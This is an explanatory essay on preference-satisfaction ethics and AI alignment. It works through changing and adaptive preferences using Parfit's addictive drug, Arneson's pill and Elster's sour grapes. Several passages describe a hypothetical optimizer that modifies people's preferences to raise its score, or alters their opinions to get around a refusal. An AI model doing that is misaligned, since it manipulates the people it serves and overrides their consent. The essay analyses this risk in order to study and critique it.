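# Whose preferences an AI should satisfy when people differ and some would agree to be changed

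## What it means to satisfy preferences that can change

Satisfying a person's preferences means bringing the world closer to how that person wants it to be. Many economists measure how well off people are by how well their preferences are satisfied, and a leading philosophical theory of well-being holds that a person's good consists entirely in having their preferences satisfied. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, adopted this idea. In the common formulation, which *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes and criticizes, a system infers people's preferences from their behavior or feedback and then acts to fulfill them.

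Satisfying preferences works best if they stay the same while the system changes the world. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that people adapt, drift, learn, reflect and sometimes set out to change what they value. A system that deals with them every day can also cause the change. It can then close a gap between what people want and what they get by changing either what they get or what they want. The choice is harder in a population, where people want incompatible things, some do not care, and some would willingly let a machine alter their preferences.

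### Preference and satisfaction

A preference is someone's comparison between options, such as "Maria would rather have tea than coffee." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses roughly this definition and reserves "indifference" for cases where a person ranks two things equally. Having no ranking at all is different. Someone asked whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct may have no answer, and it would be a mistake to record her as indifferent.

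Preferences can also have strengths, which theorists usually measure with gambles. Suppose Maria prefers tea to water and water to coffee. A theorist offers her a choice between water for certain and a lottery that yields either tea or coffee, then varies the odds until she no longer minds which she takes. If that happens at a 70 percent chance of tea, water's value on her scale is 70 percent of the way from coffee's to tea's. As with temperature scales, the relative sizes of the differences are meaningful, but the zero point and the size of a unit are conventions.

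Satisfying a preference, in the sense that matters here, means fulfilling it. On the standard view, as Chris Heathwood (2016) explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, a desire is fulfilled if the desired thing happens, whether or not the person feels anything or even finds out. In everyday use, "satisfaction" can also mean a feeling of contentment. Psychologists who study happiness mostly have something like this feeling in mind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, and they measure it through self-reports.

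In two of the cases Heathwood discusses, a person has either fulfillment or contentment but not both. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly hoping the stranger would be cured. The stranger is cured, but Parfit never learns of it, so his desire is fulfilled without making him content. In the other case, a person whose spouse is secretly unfaithful may feel content while one of her strongest wishes goes unfulfilled. Parfit did not think the stranger's recovery would make his own life go better, and some philosophers disagree, but on either view what he wanted happened.

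Fulfillment is harder for a system to fake than contentment. A sedative in the water supply would make people more content but leave most people's wishes about the world as unfulfilled as before. However, a system could also fulfill preferences by changing them. Someone who comes to prefer the world as it already is really does have fulfilled preferences, not just a feeling of contentment.

### Preferences that respond to the choice

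An endogenous preference is shaped by the choice, policy or system that is supposed to satisfy it. Suppose a town must decide between a tram line and a wider road. If it builds the tram, residents take flats near the stops, get used to reading on the way to work, and within a few years would vote for the tram. If it builds the road, they buy cars and would vote for the road, so the future residents would endorse whichever option the council chose.

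The legal scholar Cass Sunstein met the same difficulty in his work on nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that steer people without forbidding anything. A good nudge, by his test, makes people better off as they themselves judge it. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) distinguishes cases in which people have clear preferences beforehand, or a self-control problem to overcome, from cases in which the nudge itself produces the preferences by which they later judge it. In the second kind of case, the test does not give a single answer.

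A modification is a deliberate change to what a person prefers. Parents who serve olives every week until their child likes them are modifying the child's preferences. Giving someone information can look similar. A shopper who buys fluoride toothpaste because she thinks it prevents cavities will stop buying it if she no longer believes that, but she will still want healthy teeth. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that much apparent preference change, including addiction and fashion, can be explained by stable preferences and changes in prices and information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that such models can represent every case.

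This disagreement matters because if every change in preference were a change in belief, an AI could aim at what people would want if they knew more. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* treats this as a partial solution. The approach does not help when a person's informed preferences change through drift, her own decision or a transforming experience, because she had no mistake to correct.

People also have second-order preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes.

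### One choice for three people

An optimizer is a system that picks whichever action scores highest on a stated goal. A simple example is a route planner set to minimize travel time, which will send traffic past a school to save a minute because its goal doesn't include the school. An optimizer that serves several people also needs a form of aggregation, a rule that turns their preferences into one decision. The simplest rule is to add up scores. For example, friends choosing a restaurant can each rate every option out of ten and go to the one with the highest total.

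Suppose an AI chooses between A and B for three people who have to share the result. For example, A might turn the one empty building in their village into a sports hall, while B would make it a library.

| Person | Value of A | Value of B | Attitude to modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 9 | 0 | refuses |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | unknown |
| Cleo | 0 | 8 | would accept |
| Sum | 14 | 13 | |

The optimizer picks A by a single point, but that margin deserves some suspicion, because adding the scores assumes that a point means the same for Ada as for Cleo. Their choices among gambles can't establish this, since they don't fix the size of each person's unit. If we double Cleo's numbers, they describe her choices among gambles just as well, but B now wins by 21 to 14. Cost-benefit analysts get around this by converting everything to money, and utilitarian philosophers by supposing a common unit of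 value, but people disagree about both conversions. We can still assume the numbers are perfectly comparable here, because the trouble with modification arises even if they are.

Suppose the AI can change Cleo so that she values A at 10 and B at 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists changing at least one of the conflicting preferences among five common methods of settling a conflict, alongside adding preferences up and majority rule. It gives the example of people whose views converge as they negotiate. But negotiators revise their own preferences in response to one another, whereas the AI, a third party, would change Cleo's to raise the score.

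The score then depends on which of Cleo's preferences we use to judge the outcome. The earlier standard uses the preferences a person had before a modification, and the later standard uses the ones she has after it. If there is no modification, the two standards give the same result.

| Action | Sum by the earlier standard | Sum by the later standard |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A, leave Cleo as she is | 14 | 14 |
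| Choose B, leave Cleo as she is | 13 | 13 |
| Choose A, change Cleo | 14 | 24 |
| Choose B, change Cleo | 13 | 5 |

Both columns are arithmetically correct, and A scores higher in both. Changing Cleo gains ten points by the later standard and none by the earlier one. With a small change to the example, the standards also disagree about whether A or B is better. Suppose Ada is willing to be changed and Cleo refuses, and the AI changes Ada's scores for A and B from 9 and 0 to 0 and 10. B now scores 23 by the later standard, while the earlier standard still favors A by 14 to 13. In both versions, an AI that follows the later standard and respects refusals lets whoever refused decide the outcome.

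### The case for each standard

Satisfaction depends on both the state of the world and a set of preferences, and the instruction to "maximize satisfaction" doesn't specify which set. That omission is easy to miss when each person has only one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) raises the open question of whether AI systems should satisfy people's past, present or future preferences. *Constructive Alignment* concludes that a definition of alignment based only on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that gets their agreement by shaping what they want.

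The earlier standard draws support from the view, held by many philosophers, that beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit. A belief should match the world, whereas a desire calls for the world to match it. On this view, changing Cleo until she wants what she is about to get is like filling a customer's order by rewriting the order form. The later standard also gives an optimizer a reason to make people easy to please, a danger that *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* traces to earlier work. If the AI could change all three villagers, it could make each one value the cheaper option at 10 and score 30 points, whatever they had wanted before.

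Still, the later standard has a good deal of common sense behind it. Heathwood imagines wanting for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, then becoming strongly averse to it as the day approaches. Pushing him out of the plane to honor the old wish would not benefit him. Similarly, the changed Cleo is the one who will live next to the sports hall, and it seems odd to tell her that the hall is bad for her because of a wish she no longer has. A strict earlier standard is also hard to reconcile with education. People take up an art form partly to become people who appreciate it, but the earlier standard gives their later enjoyment only as much weight as they gave it when they signed up.

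Yet some wishes still seem to matter after the person no longer holds them. Most of us follow what the dead wanted done with their remains. Heathwood reports a proposal that certain desires are conditional on their own persistence, meaning that we want them fulfilled only if we still have them when the time comes. The skydiving wish is conditional in this way, but wishes about burial are not. Cleo's wish for the library could be either sort. If it is like an appetite for lunch, little is lost when it goes. If she wants the library because she thinks the village children need one, then she wants it built even if she later stops caring, and learning that an AI can make her stop caring gives her no reason to settle for the hall.

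The skydiver also differs from Cleo in that his aversion developed on its own, while her change would come from the same system that gets extra points for it. The skydiving case therefore supports deferring to a new preference once a person has it, but not producing one.

The 10 may also not reflect a genuine preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the philosopher Elijah Millgram's example of a car salesman who makes himself like the useless accessories he has to sell. When he loses the job, the dealer offers him a car with all of them, and he declines to act on his liking because he remembers how he acquired it. Millgram concluded that the desire was never genuine, and that people can adopt a preference at will only if they forget its origin or also take on the commitments that go with a real preference. If he is right, an optimizer using the later standard has a reason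 to make Cleo forget how the preference arose, and few people would count that in its favor.

### Not caring, and saying yes

Ben's row in the table shows that he does not care whether A or B happens. It leaves open whether he cares about being modified, and the two easily come apart. A man with no interest in football may not mind who wins the cup and still be furious to learn that someone had hypnotized him into supporting a team. An unconcerned person, in the sense used from here on, is indifferent between the options at stake and may have strong views about his own mind. The distinction matters because Ben is such a convenient target. Raise his value for A from 5 to 10 and A scores 19 by the later standard, with Cleo untouched and no wish of Ben's for B overridden. (What weight his two fives should carry in the first place is a question about rules for shared decisions.)

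The other kind of indifference, not caring whether one's own preferences change, has a precedent in a 1971 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture handout on the paper contrasts two addicts who each want to take the drug and also want not to. The unwilling addict wants to act on the desire to abstain, while the other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which desire she acts on. She may still feel both desires strongly, just as Cleo can care a great deal about the library without caring whether that changes.

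Requiring that a second-order preference support any modification would protect the unwilling addict, who wants help. But the rule gives no guidance for the wanton or for the many people who never think about their desires. Heathwood raises a related objection to theories of well-being that count only the desires a person wants to have: they would imply that the lives of unreflective people and animals are worthless.

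Saying that Cleo "would accept" modification could mean that she wants the change, as a smoker wants to lose the craving, or that she doesn't mind it. If she wants it, the change fulfills a preference she already has, so the earlier standard provides a reason to go ahead, although the table has no entry for that preference. If she doesn't mind, the earlier standard gives 14 with or without the modification, so her consent removes an objection to the change but doesn't provide a reason for it. In both cases she consents in advance, provided that her consent is valid, and medicine and law have their own conditions for validity.

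Approval given only after a change is different from consent given beforehand. If the AI changes Cleo without asking and she then says she is delighted, her delight is one of the changes the AI made. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same weakness in people's verdicts on life-changing choices. People might be happy either way, so their own judgment does not settle which way was better. Approval cannot be evidence that a procedure was good if the procedure guarantees it, but later approval still counts for something when the person could have disapproved. An adult who thanks her parents for making her practice piano for years, for example, might well have resented them, as many do.

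Even if everyone agrees on every number in the table, three questions remain for any system that can change the people it serves. The first is whether to count Ben, and whether to count the Cleo who would exist after the change as well as the one who exists now. The second is whether to judge the result by the earlier standard or the later one. The third is what consent changes. Cleo's consent might make 24 the true measure of how well the three have done, or it might only make it permissible to alter her while the measure stays at 14.

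## Parfit's addictive drug and desires created in order to be satisfied

In the village example, the AI took away Cleo's wish for a library and gave her a wish for a sports hall. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit described a simpler case, in which a person keeps all her desires and gains one more that she can always fulfill. This isolates the question of whether it does a person any good to gain a desire just so that she can fulfill it.

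### How the sum favors the drug

Parfit addresses a reader who thinks that fulfilled desires add up to a good life. He says he will improve her life by injecting her with an addictive drug. From then on, she will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if she doesn't fulfill it within an hour. She always fulfills it in time, because Parfit gives her ample supplies of the drug. The injections aren't pleasant or painful either, and she spends the rest of each day as she does now.

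Parfit supposes that the reader would refuse the drug and, if given it anyway, would always regret being an addict. But her objection need not be strong. She may dislike the thought of being addicted to anything, and she has to remember to carry the drug with her. These concerns are minor compared with her desire for the drug each morning.

A summative theory, in Parfit's terms, adds up all of a person's desires about her own life. Each fulfilled desire gets a positive number and each unfulfilled one a negative number, and stronger desires get numbers further from zero. Suppose that for Ada, who refuses modification, the wish not to be an addict has a strength of 3 and the craving would have a strength of 10.

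| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Wish not to be an addict, each day | +3 | −3 |
| Craving for the drug, each day | none | +10 |
| Sum for one day | 3 | 7 |
| Sum for a year | 1,095 | 2,555 |

The drug makes Ada's life better by 1,460 points a year, even though the table counts her objection every day and not just once, when she turns down the offer. The injection counts as a benefit whenever the craving is more than twice as strong as the wish, so if she objected more strongly, a more addictive drug would still come out as a benefit. The points are also real, since she wants the injection each morning and gets it.

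Parfit found this conclusion implausible. He also rejected an obvious repair, which is to ignore any desire that a person would prefer not to have, because it would imply that agony is not bad for the person suffering it. On his account, a sensation is painful because the person feeling it wants it to stop. Someone in agony therefore has a very strong desire not to be in that state, and she would prefer not to have that desire, since without it she would not be in pain.

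### Preferences about whole stretches of life

Parfit's solution is to count only global preferences, which are about some part of a person's life considered as a whole, or about her whole life. Ada's wish not to live as an addict is global. Her craving on any given morning is local, and Parfit leaves it out because she already took all those mornings into account when she decided that she didn't want to live that way. If only the global wish counts, Ada scores 3 a day without the drug and minus 3 with it.

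Parfit supports the move with a choice between fifty superb years and an unlimited number of years that are barely worth living. If a superb year is worth 100 points and a drab one is worth 1, the drab life has the higher total after 5,000 years. Parfit thinks it would still be the worse life, and he expects that he would globally prefer the fifty years whichever life he had. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, replies with a series of lives between these two. Most people would take a life twice as long if each year were about 95 percent as good. They would presumably take the next doubling too, and enough doublings lead to the drab life. Anyone who accepts every step and still prefers the fifty years has inconsistent global preferences, so those preferences are an unreliable basis for judging which life is better.

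Some people have no global preference about addiction. Suppose Ben has never thought about it, and the injections don't prompt him to. On a strictly global theory, his cravings don't count because they are local, so the drug makes his life neither better nor worse. That is easier to accept than calling the drug a benefit, but the same rule also excludes Ben's toothaches unless he has a view about his toothaches as a whole. Heathwood imagines someone who has no global desires and takes life one day at a time. On this theory, nothing in that person's life counts, however happy or miserable the days are.

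The global theory implies that the addiction is good for Cleo if she would welcome it. Parfit reaches the opposite conclusion in his example only because he assumes that the victim doesn't want the drug beforehand and regrets it afterwards.

But a drug could change the global preference as well. Suppose a second version of the drug also makes Ada glad to be an addict, with a strength of 9. We can judge this version by using Parfit's method for comparing lives in which a person would have different preferences. He imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*. Whichever he chose, he might never regret it, so if we went only by the preferences he ends up with, each evening would be better than the other. He concludes that we should compare the preferences he would have in each alternative and favor the alternative that fulfills the stronger preferences. If he would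 be mildly glad to have gone to the party and very glad to have read *King Lear*, then reading gives him the better evening.

Under this rule, the global theory now recommends injecting Ada, because she fulfills a global preference of strength 3 without the drug and one of strength 9 with the second version. The theory protects her only from drugs that don't change her opinion of them. An optimizer that scored itself by global preferences could get around her refusal by changing that opinion along with the craving.

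### The comparison with coffee

Heathwood doubts that Parfit's drug is a good counterexample to summing. He finds the definition of a global preference unclear, since on any morning Ada could consider that day's injection as a whole, which would seem to make her craving global too. He also doubts that the case is possible. Ada strongly wants the injection, knows she is getting it and still wants it while it happens, yet supposedly feels no pleasure. But on Parfit's own account, an experience is pleasant if the person having it wants it, so the injections should be pleasant.

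If the drug is pleasant and does no harm, Heathwood sees no difference between Parfit giving it to someone and a friend introducing her to something she comes to crave every day, such as morning coffee. The word "addiction" may distort our judgment, because psychologists normally apply it to habits that cause serious trouble. Ada still wishes she weren't addicted, but Heathwood compares her wish to the aversion to innocent pleasures that a strict religious upbringing can leave in someone. It would be best for that person to lose the aversion, but if she can't, she is better off enjoying the pleasures despite her weaker wish to avoid them.

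The coffee comparison works well for a pleasant drug. It is less convincing for a bare urge, such as some people's urge to keep checking their phones, if people can have such urges without being attracted to what they are about to do. Heathwood thinks the link between desire and pleasure holds for only one sense of "desire." A system that infers preferences from behavior could easily mistake an urge for an attraction, because both can lead a person to repeat the same behavior. The comparison also leaves out consent, since the friend only offers coffee, whereas Parfit injects the drug. Someone could agree with Heathwood that the drug would be good for Ada and still think that nobody may give it to her against her will.

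### No credit for extra desires

Christoph Fehige would not count the ten points for Ada's satisfied craving. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), he argues that a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference at all, a doctrine he calls antifrustrationism. "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences," he writes. Frustrated preferences still count as bad. Ada's life without the drug therefore contains nothing bad in this respect, while her life with it contains an unfulfilled wish of strength 3 every day, so the drug harms her however strong the craving is.

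Antifrustrationism also changes the village example. Suppose the AI counts only how far each person falls short of the option she likes best. The sports hall leaves Cleo 8 points short and the library leaves Ada 9 short, so the AI picks the hall. By the later standard, it can then reduce Cleo's shortfall to zero either by making her love the hall or by making her indifferent. It therefore has a reason to remove her wish for the library, but no reason to make her love the hall as well. By the earlier standard, her wish would still count after she lost it, so removing it would not reduce the shortfall. Removing a desire that would have been satisfied anyway does not change the score.

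The doctrine has troubling implications in ordinary cases. If a girl takes up the violin, enjoys a hundred evenings of playing, and can't get a ticket to one concert, the doctrine counts the missed concert against her new interest but gives the happy evenings no weight. It implies that she would have been better off never wanting to play, unless playing helps her fulfill some other desire. It also implies that a single frustrated wish makes a whole life worse than no life, however many other wishes the person fulfilled. In *Antifrustrationism*, an older call for research, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing future suffering, lists eight critiques of the doctrine and asks how a supporter could answer them.

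### Arneson's pill

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a pill that removes desires as well as adding them. In his example, he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would remove those attachments and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. These are easy to get, so his lifetime well-being would go up.

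On a summative theory, he should take the pill. A global theory doesn't avoid this result, because his global preferences would disappear with the rest. Even antifrustrationism favors the pill if only his later desires count, since someone who wants only television is rarely disappointed. John Rawls objected that theories of this kind turn us into "bare persons," ready to abandon any loyalty for greater satisfaction. The problem has the same structure as the familiar objection that utilitarianism would permit killing someone and replacing him with a happier person, except that here desires are replaced rather than people.

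Preference-affecting views are meant to rule out the replacement. On these views, it is good to satisfy the preferences people have, but neutral to create new preferences in order to satisfy them. They are modeled on a view in population ethics that favors making people happy but is neutral about creating happy people. Suppose Arneson's present attachments score 80 if he keeps his life and 10 if he takes the pill, while the new desires would score 95. If we count all these desires, the pill scores 105 and his present life scores 80. A preference-affecting view leaves out the 95, because those desires would exist only if he took the pill, so his present life comes out ahead by 80 to 10.

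One version counts only the preferences that exist now, which amounts to a strict earlier standard. Another counts those that will exist whatever we choose, including some future desires. For example, a boy who hates spelling will want to be able to write a letter when he is thirty, whichever school his parents pick, so they can weigh that later wish against his present dislike.

Dale Dorsey defends a similar rule for decisions about one's own good, under which a fact can't be a reason for an action if it becomes a reason only because of that action. His example is Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the final tests, which she would pass, or take a pill that makes her prefer to stay a pilot. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be a mistake. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence*, answers that Faith would be just as well off either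 way, and that our sense that the pill is a mistake may come from how long she has wanted to go to space, the prestige of astronauts, and a dislike of mind-altering pills.

Heathwood therefore describes a man called Riesen, who can paint his house white or gray. Riesen prefers white now, would come to prefer gray if he thought about it a little longer, and will be happy with whichever he picks. It doesn't seem to matter whether he keeps thinking. Heathwood concludes that changing your desires to fit the world is as good for you as changing the world to fit your desires. The paint example is weak support for such a general conclusion, because Riesen's preference for white is more like an appetite for lunch than like Arneson's love for Sam.

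Heathwood's last case is harder to set aside. Steven has severe depression, and either of two drugs would cure it. One would also make him prefer cold weather, and the other warm weather. He lives in Fargo, North Dakota, and will stay there. He doesn't care now what the weather is like, which kind he comes to prefer, or whether he will like the climate he lives in. Clearly he should take the drug that makes him like the cold. But he will want cold weather only if he takes that drug, so on Dorsey's rule his later enjoyment of the winters is no reason to take it.

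Antifrustrationism does better here, because the other drug would give Steven a desire that would be frustrated every winter in Fargo. A preference-affecting view can do the same by counting created desires against a choice if they will go unfulfilled, but never in its favor if they will be fulfilled. To distinguish Fehige's view from Heathwood's, we would need a third drug that cures the depression without affecting Steven's taste in weather. Heathwood's view would rank it below the drug for liking the cold, while antifrustrationism would rank the two equally. It is much less obvious which view is right about that.

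### When replacement seems good

Preference-affecting views have the most trouble with changes that nearly everyone welcomes. Suppose a girl's parents take her swimming, she loves it, and within a year she has lost interest in her dolls. If creating and satisfying her new desire adds nothing, it is hard to say what she gained. A defender can reply that she was already disposed to enjoy the water and her parents only helped her find out. Swimming also serves desires she would have had anyway, such as to have friends and avoid boredom.

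These replies cover most childhood interests, but without a limit they would cover too much, because in a sense Arneson is also disposed to love television if he takes the pill. The defender has to distinguish discovering a liking from installing one, which is hard to do for tastes that take years of training.

*The Desire Machine*, a philosophy paper about a similar problem, imagines surgery that makes a person want everything that actually happens. If we judge a change by the desires people had before it, growing up was a mistake, because we gave up most of what we wanted as children. Judging by the desires people have afterwards implies that the person should have the surgery, because all her new desires would be satisfied. She would then approve of every injustice and become lethargic, with no reason to change anything.

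The paper considers a requirement that new desires coherently extend the old ones. That would rule out the surgery, but an adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of a five-year-old's either. Its preferred answer is to give a satisfied desire more weight the more worthwhile its object is. This makes the patient worse off, because much of what she now wants isn't worth wanting, but it also means that her good no longer depends only on what she wants. An AI that used this answer would need a standard for what is worth wanting, and would have to apply it to people who disagree with that standard.

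A mixed view gives created desires some weight but requires the gain to pass a threshold. Arneson's 25 extra points might not justify the pill, while 500 might. However, a fixed threshold would stop protecting him once someone made a pill with a large enough gain to pass it.

### What consent changes

The views differ most clearly over people who don't object. Suppose that Ada refuses the drug with a strength of 3, Ben doesn't mind either way, and Cleo wants it with a strength of 3. If the drug creates a craving of strength 10 and leaves their opinions of addiction alone, it changes each person's daily score as follows:

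| View | Ada refuses | Ben doesn't mind | Cleo wants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed desires | +4 | +10 | +16 |
| Global preferences | −6 | 0 | +6 |
| Antifrustrationism | −3 | 0 | +3 |
| Preference-affecting | −6 | 0 | +6 |

On the summative view, consent increases the benefit but isn't necessary for it. On the other three views, satisfying the craving has no value in itself, so there is no reason to give Ben the drug, and Cleo's wish is the only reason to give it to her. The global and preference-affecting views give different results if the drug also makes Ada glad to be an addict. Her global score then changes from −6 to +6, while on a preference-affecting view her original refusal still counts.

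Heathwood, who defends summing, thinks that people may refuse what would benefit them most. He imagines a billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a pill that will gradually make you want them all. Heathwood thinks he would be better off accepting, but he would still refuse. He doesn't think refusing would be irrational, though he leaves open what makes it rational.

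On a preference-affecting view, Arneson's consent counts in favor of the pill only if he wants the change. If he cares more about being content than about Sam, philosophy and his bicycle combined, the pill gives him what he now wants most. If he merely doesn't mind having his desires changed, he still loves Sam, and that love counts against the pill as much as it did before he consented.

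## People content with little because of their circumstances

Parfit's drug and Arneson's pill are deliberate ways to change what a person wants. Poverty and custom can also change it, without anyone intending to. In the village example, Ben gives the sports hall and the library five points each. Suppose the village has always kept his family out of its public buildings. His scores might then reflect what he has learned to expect, and an optimizer that used these scores without adjustment would count no loss to him if the village kept him out again.

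### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster calls a preference adaptive if it forms as a person adjusts what she wants to what she can get, and his term has become the usual name for this problem. He opens a chapter of *Sour Grapes* (1983) by quoting La Fontaine's version of the fable, in which a starving fox sees ripe grapes on a high trellis. The fox can't reach them, so he declares that they are green and fit only for louts.

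On Elster's account, a person with adaptive preferences doesn't decide to adjust. Ingrid Robeyns, in *The Capability Approach and Adaptive Preferences*, describes the process as a non-conscious reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach. Elster contrasts it with character planning, in which someone sets out to change her own desires. A runner whose knee gives out may take up swimming and work at enjoying it, knowing why she is doing so and without having to tell herself that running was never fun. The runner and the fox in the fable of the sour grapes both end up wanting only what they can have, so an observer who knew only their present wants couldn't tell which process had produced them.

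La Fontaine ends his fable by asking whether the fox's response wasn't better than complaining. It's a fair question, and the fox's contentment is not the objection to him. Elster also quotes the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, who thought the fox's attitude would be good Buddhism if he had seen through desire itself instead of deceiving himself about the grapes.

In *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes two ways Elster tries to identify adaptation. The first is to check whether a preference reverses when circumstances do, as adaptive preferences tend to. Someone who prefers the country while living there and the city after moving has probably adapted, whereas someone who has learned from experience usually keeps her new preference when she goes back. The second is to check whether the person is free to act on a want and free not to, in which case necessity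 can't have shaped it. Someone without that freedom may still have a want that necessity didn't shape, since a monk behind a locked gate may have wanted to stay anyway.

### Why satisfied wants can't justify the choice that shaped them

Elster aimed his argument at utilitarians who judge a social choice by how well it satisfies people's wants. Suppose a council must decide whether to let a fox into a vineyard. The fox says the grapes are sour, so the council records no loss to him if it keeps the gate shut. But he thinks they are sour only because he was convinced he would never get any. The council is then justifying the closed gate with a preference that the closed gate produced. Elster asks why satisfying wants should be the criterion when they may come from a process that "preempts the choice."

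Richard Holton, in his preface to Elster's *Sour Grapes*, separates two complaints about satisfying preferences that have adapted to circumstances. The first is that if preferences adapted without limit, any decision would satisfy them, so an instruction to satisfy them would give no guidance. The town choosing between a tram and a road was in roughly that position. The second complaint is that satisfying such preferences doesn't seem right intuitively, even when we know how to do it.

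Utilitarians have a partial answer. The fox loses nothing only if the council holds his present preferences fixed. With the gate open, he would probably want the grapes after all and eat them, so a theory that adds up the fulfilled desires in each alternative counts the closed gate as a loss. (On Fehige's antifrustrationism, only the fox's hunger counts against the closed gate, because a desire he never forms can't go unfulfilled.) But the council would then have to know what the fox would want in circumstances it has never let him experience, and it can't find out by asking him now.

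Elster's main historical example is the Industrial Revolution, which may have made people both richer and more frustrated, because their wants grew faster than their means. Suppose a woman on a farm wants three things and has all of them. Forty years later, she lives in a factory town, where she wants eight things and has five of them, including the original three. If she gains a point for each thing she wants and has, and loses a point for each thing she wants and lacks, her score falls from three to two.

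| Wants used to judge her life | On the farm | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the time | 3 | 2 |
| Her earlier wants | 3 | 3 |
| Her later wants | −2 | 2 |

If we judge each period by the wants she had at the time, she was better off on the farm. If we judge both periods by the wants she had on the farm, the move made no difference, and if we judge both by the wants she has in the town, it was a large improvement. We can't use her contentment on the farm to choose between the rows, since she may have been content because she had never seen the other five things. The last row isn't obviously right either, because she acquired the wants that now make the farm look poor by living in the town.

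Elster suggested measuring a person's autonomy by how many things she wants to do but isn't free to do, because such wants show that her preferences haven't simply adapted to her situation. Nussbaum finds this too romantic about striving. Children stop wanting to fly like birds and are probably better off for it. Nussbaum herself once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and most people who dream of basketball stardom eventually accept their height. They all adapted to what they couldn't have, more or less like the fox who decided the grapes he couldn't reach were sour, but nobody proposes reviving their old ambitions.

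Nussbaum thinks the industrial workers were different because they wanted things to which people have a right, such as political equality and a decent living. If she is right, we need a view about what people are entitled to, as well as an understanding of how preferences form, to identify the troubling adaptations.

### The widows near Calcutta and Jayamma

The economist Amartya Sen argued that deprived people may complain less without being any better off. His best-known evidence is a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. According to Nussbaum, 45.6 percent of the widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent," compared with 2.5 percent of the widows. None of the widows chose "indifferent," which Sen considered the more subjective answer. Yet widows tended to be especially badly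 off in health and nutrition. Sen concluded that people who quietly accept deprivation express less dissatisfaction than their situation warrants, and that utilitarians treat this distorted measure as authoritative.

The gap is very large, but it has several possible explanations. The widows may have believed they were well, or known they were ill and seen no point in saying so. Nussbaum notes that women living under oppression often speak differently to people they trust. The widowers may have overstated their troubles, since people used to being looked after can feel unusually discontented after losing the person who did it. Nussbaum's account also compares the widows' answers with the general condition of widows, not with medical examinations of the same women.

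Even if the widows sincerely underrated their illnesses, they may still have wanted very much to be healthy. Their answers would then reflect a mistaken belief, which a doctor could correct without changing what they wanted.

Nussbaum describes Jayamma, an Indian woman who worked at a brick kiln. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. At home, Jayamma did all the housework and supported the children on her wages, while her husband spent his earnings on himself. She did not protest against either arrangement. According to Nussbaum, she thought this was how things were and wasted no time yearning for anything else. Nussbaum also calls her a great defender of her own bodily integrity, so she was not submissive in general.

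Jayamma would surely have taken a man's wage if the kiln had offered it, so in the ordinary sense she preferred higher pay. But she seems not to have thought of the lower wage as a wrong done to her, and she had good reason to think that a protest would fail. A system that inferred preferences from behavior could easily misread her silence, because it would record only that she kept working and did not complain.

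Nussbaum makes a similar point against the economist Paul Samuelson's approach, which treats a preference as whatever a person's actions reveal. The same action can come from contentment or from a shrewd estimate of the odds, and we can't tell which without some idea of what the person was trying to achieve.

Jayamma's case is good evidence that people who don't complain may still care, but weaker evidence that she had come to want less. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, objects that Nussbaum never gives a clear account of what an adaptive preference is. The vagueness matters here because someone could condemn the kiln's wages without thinking anything was wrong with Jayamma's preferences.

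### Taking people at their word

Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth acting on. His test is whether the person still stands by the preference after understanding how it formed. If the injured runner came to like swimming without planning to, but her preference passes this test, it gives her a good reason to swim. The fox would presumably fail, because he would stop believing that the grapes were sour once he saw why he believed it. The test works well for ordinary adjustments, but it is less helpful if the upbringing that lowered Jayamma's expectations also shaped the judgment she would use to assess them.

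Serene Khader rejects the assumption that deprived women can't think for themselves. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she examines preferences that work against a person's basic flourishing, that formed in bad conditions, and that the person would probably give up if she could examine them and live in better conditions. A wife who eats last and least, for example, may be keeping the peace with a family that houses and protects her, rather than believing that her hunger matters less than her husband's.

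An aid worker who notices how thin the wife is has grounds for suspicion. On Khader's approach, the worker should then talk with her about what she values and what obstacles she faces. She might want an income of her own, which would give her more say at home, and a lecture on self-respect might not help her.

The aid worker can't become suspicious without some idea of what flourishing involves, and Elizabeth Barnes warns that such ideas can be prejudiced. Disabled people often rate their lives much more highly than other people expect. A doctor may assume that they have adapted to a misfortune. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), Barnes objects that this explanation takes for granted that disability is a misfortune, which is what disabled people's testimony calls into question. If the doctor treats complaints as evidence that disability is bad and satisfaction as evidence of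 adaptation, nothing a disabled person tells him could change his mind. Someone could use the same reasoning to dismiss gay people who say they are happy to be gay.

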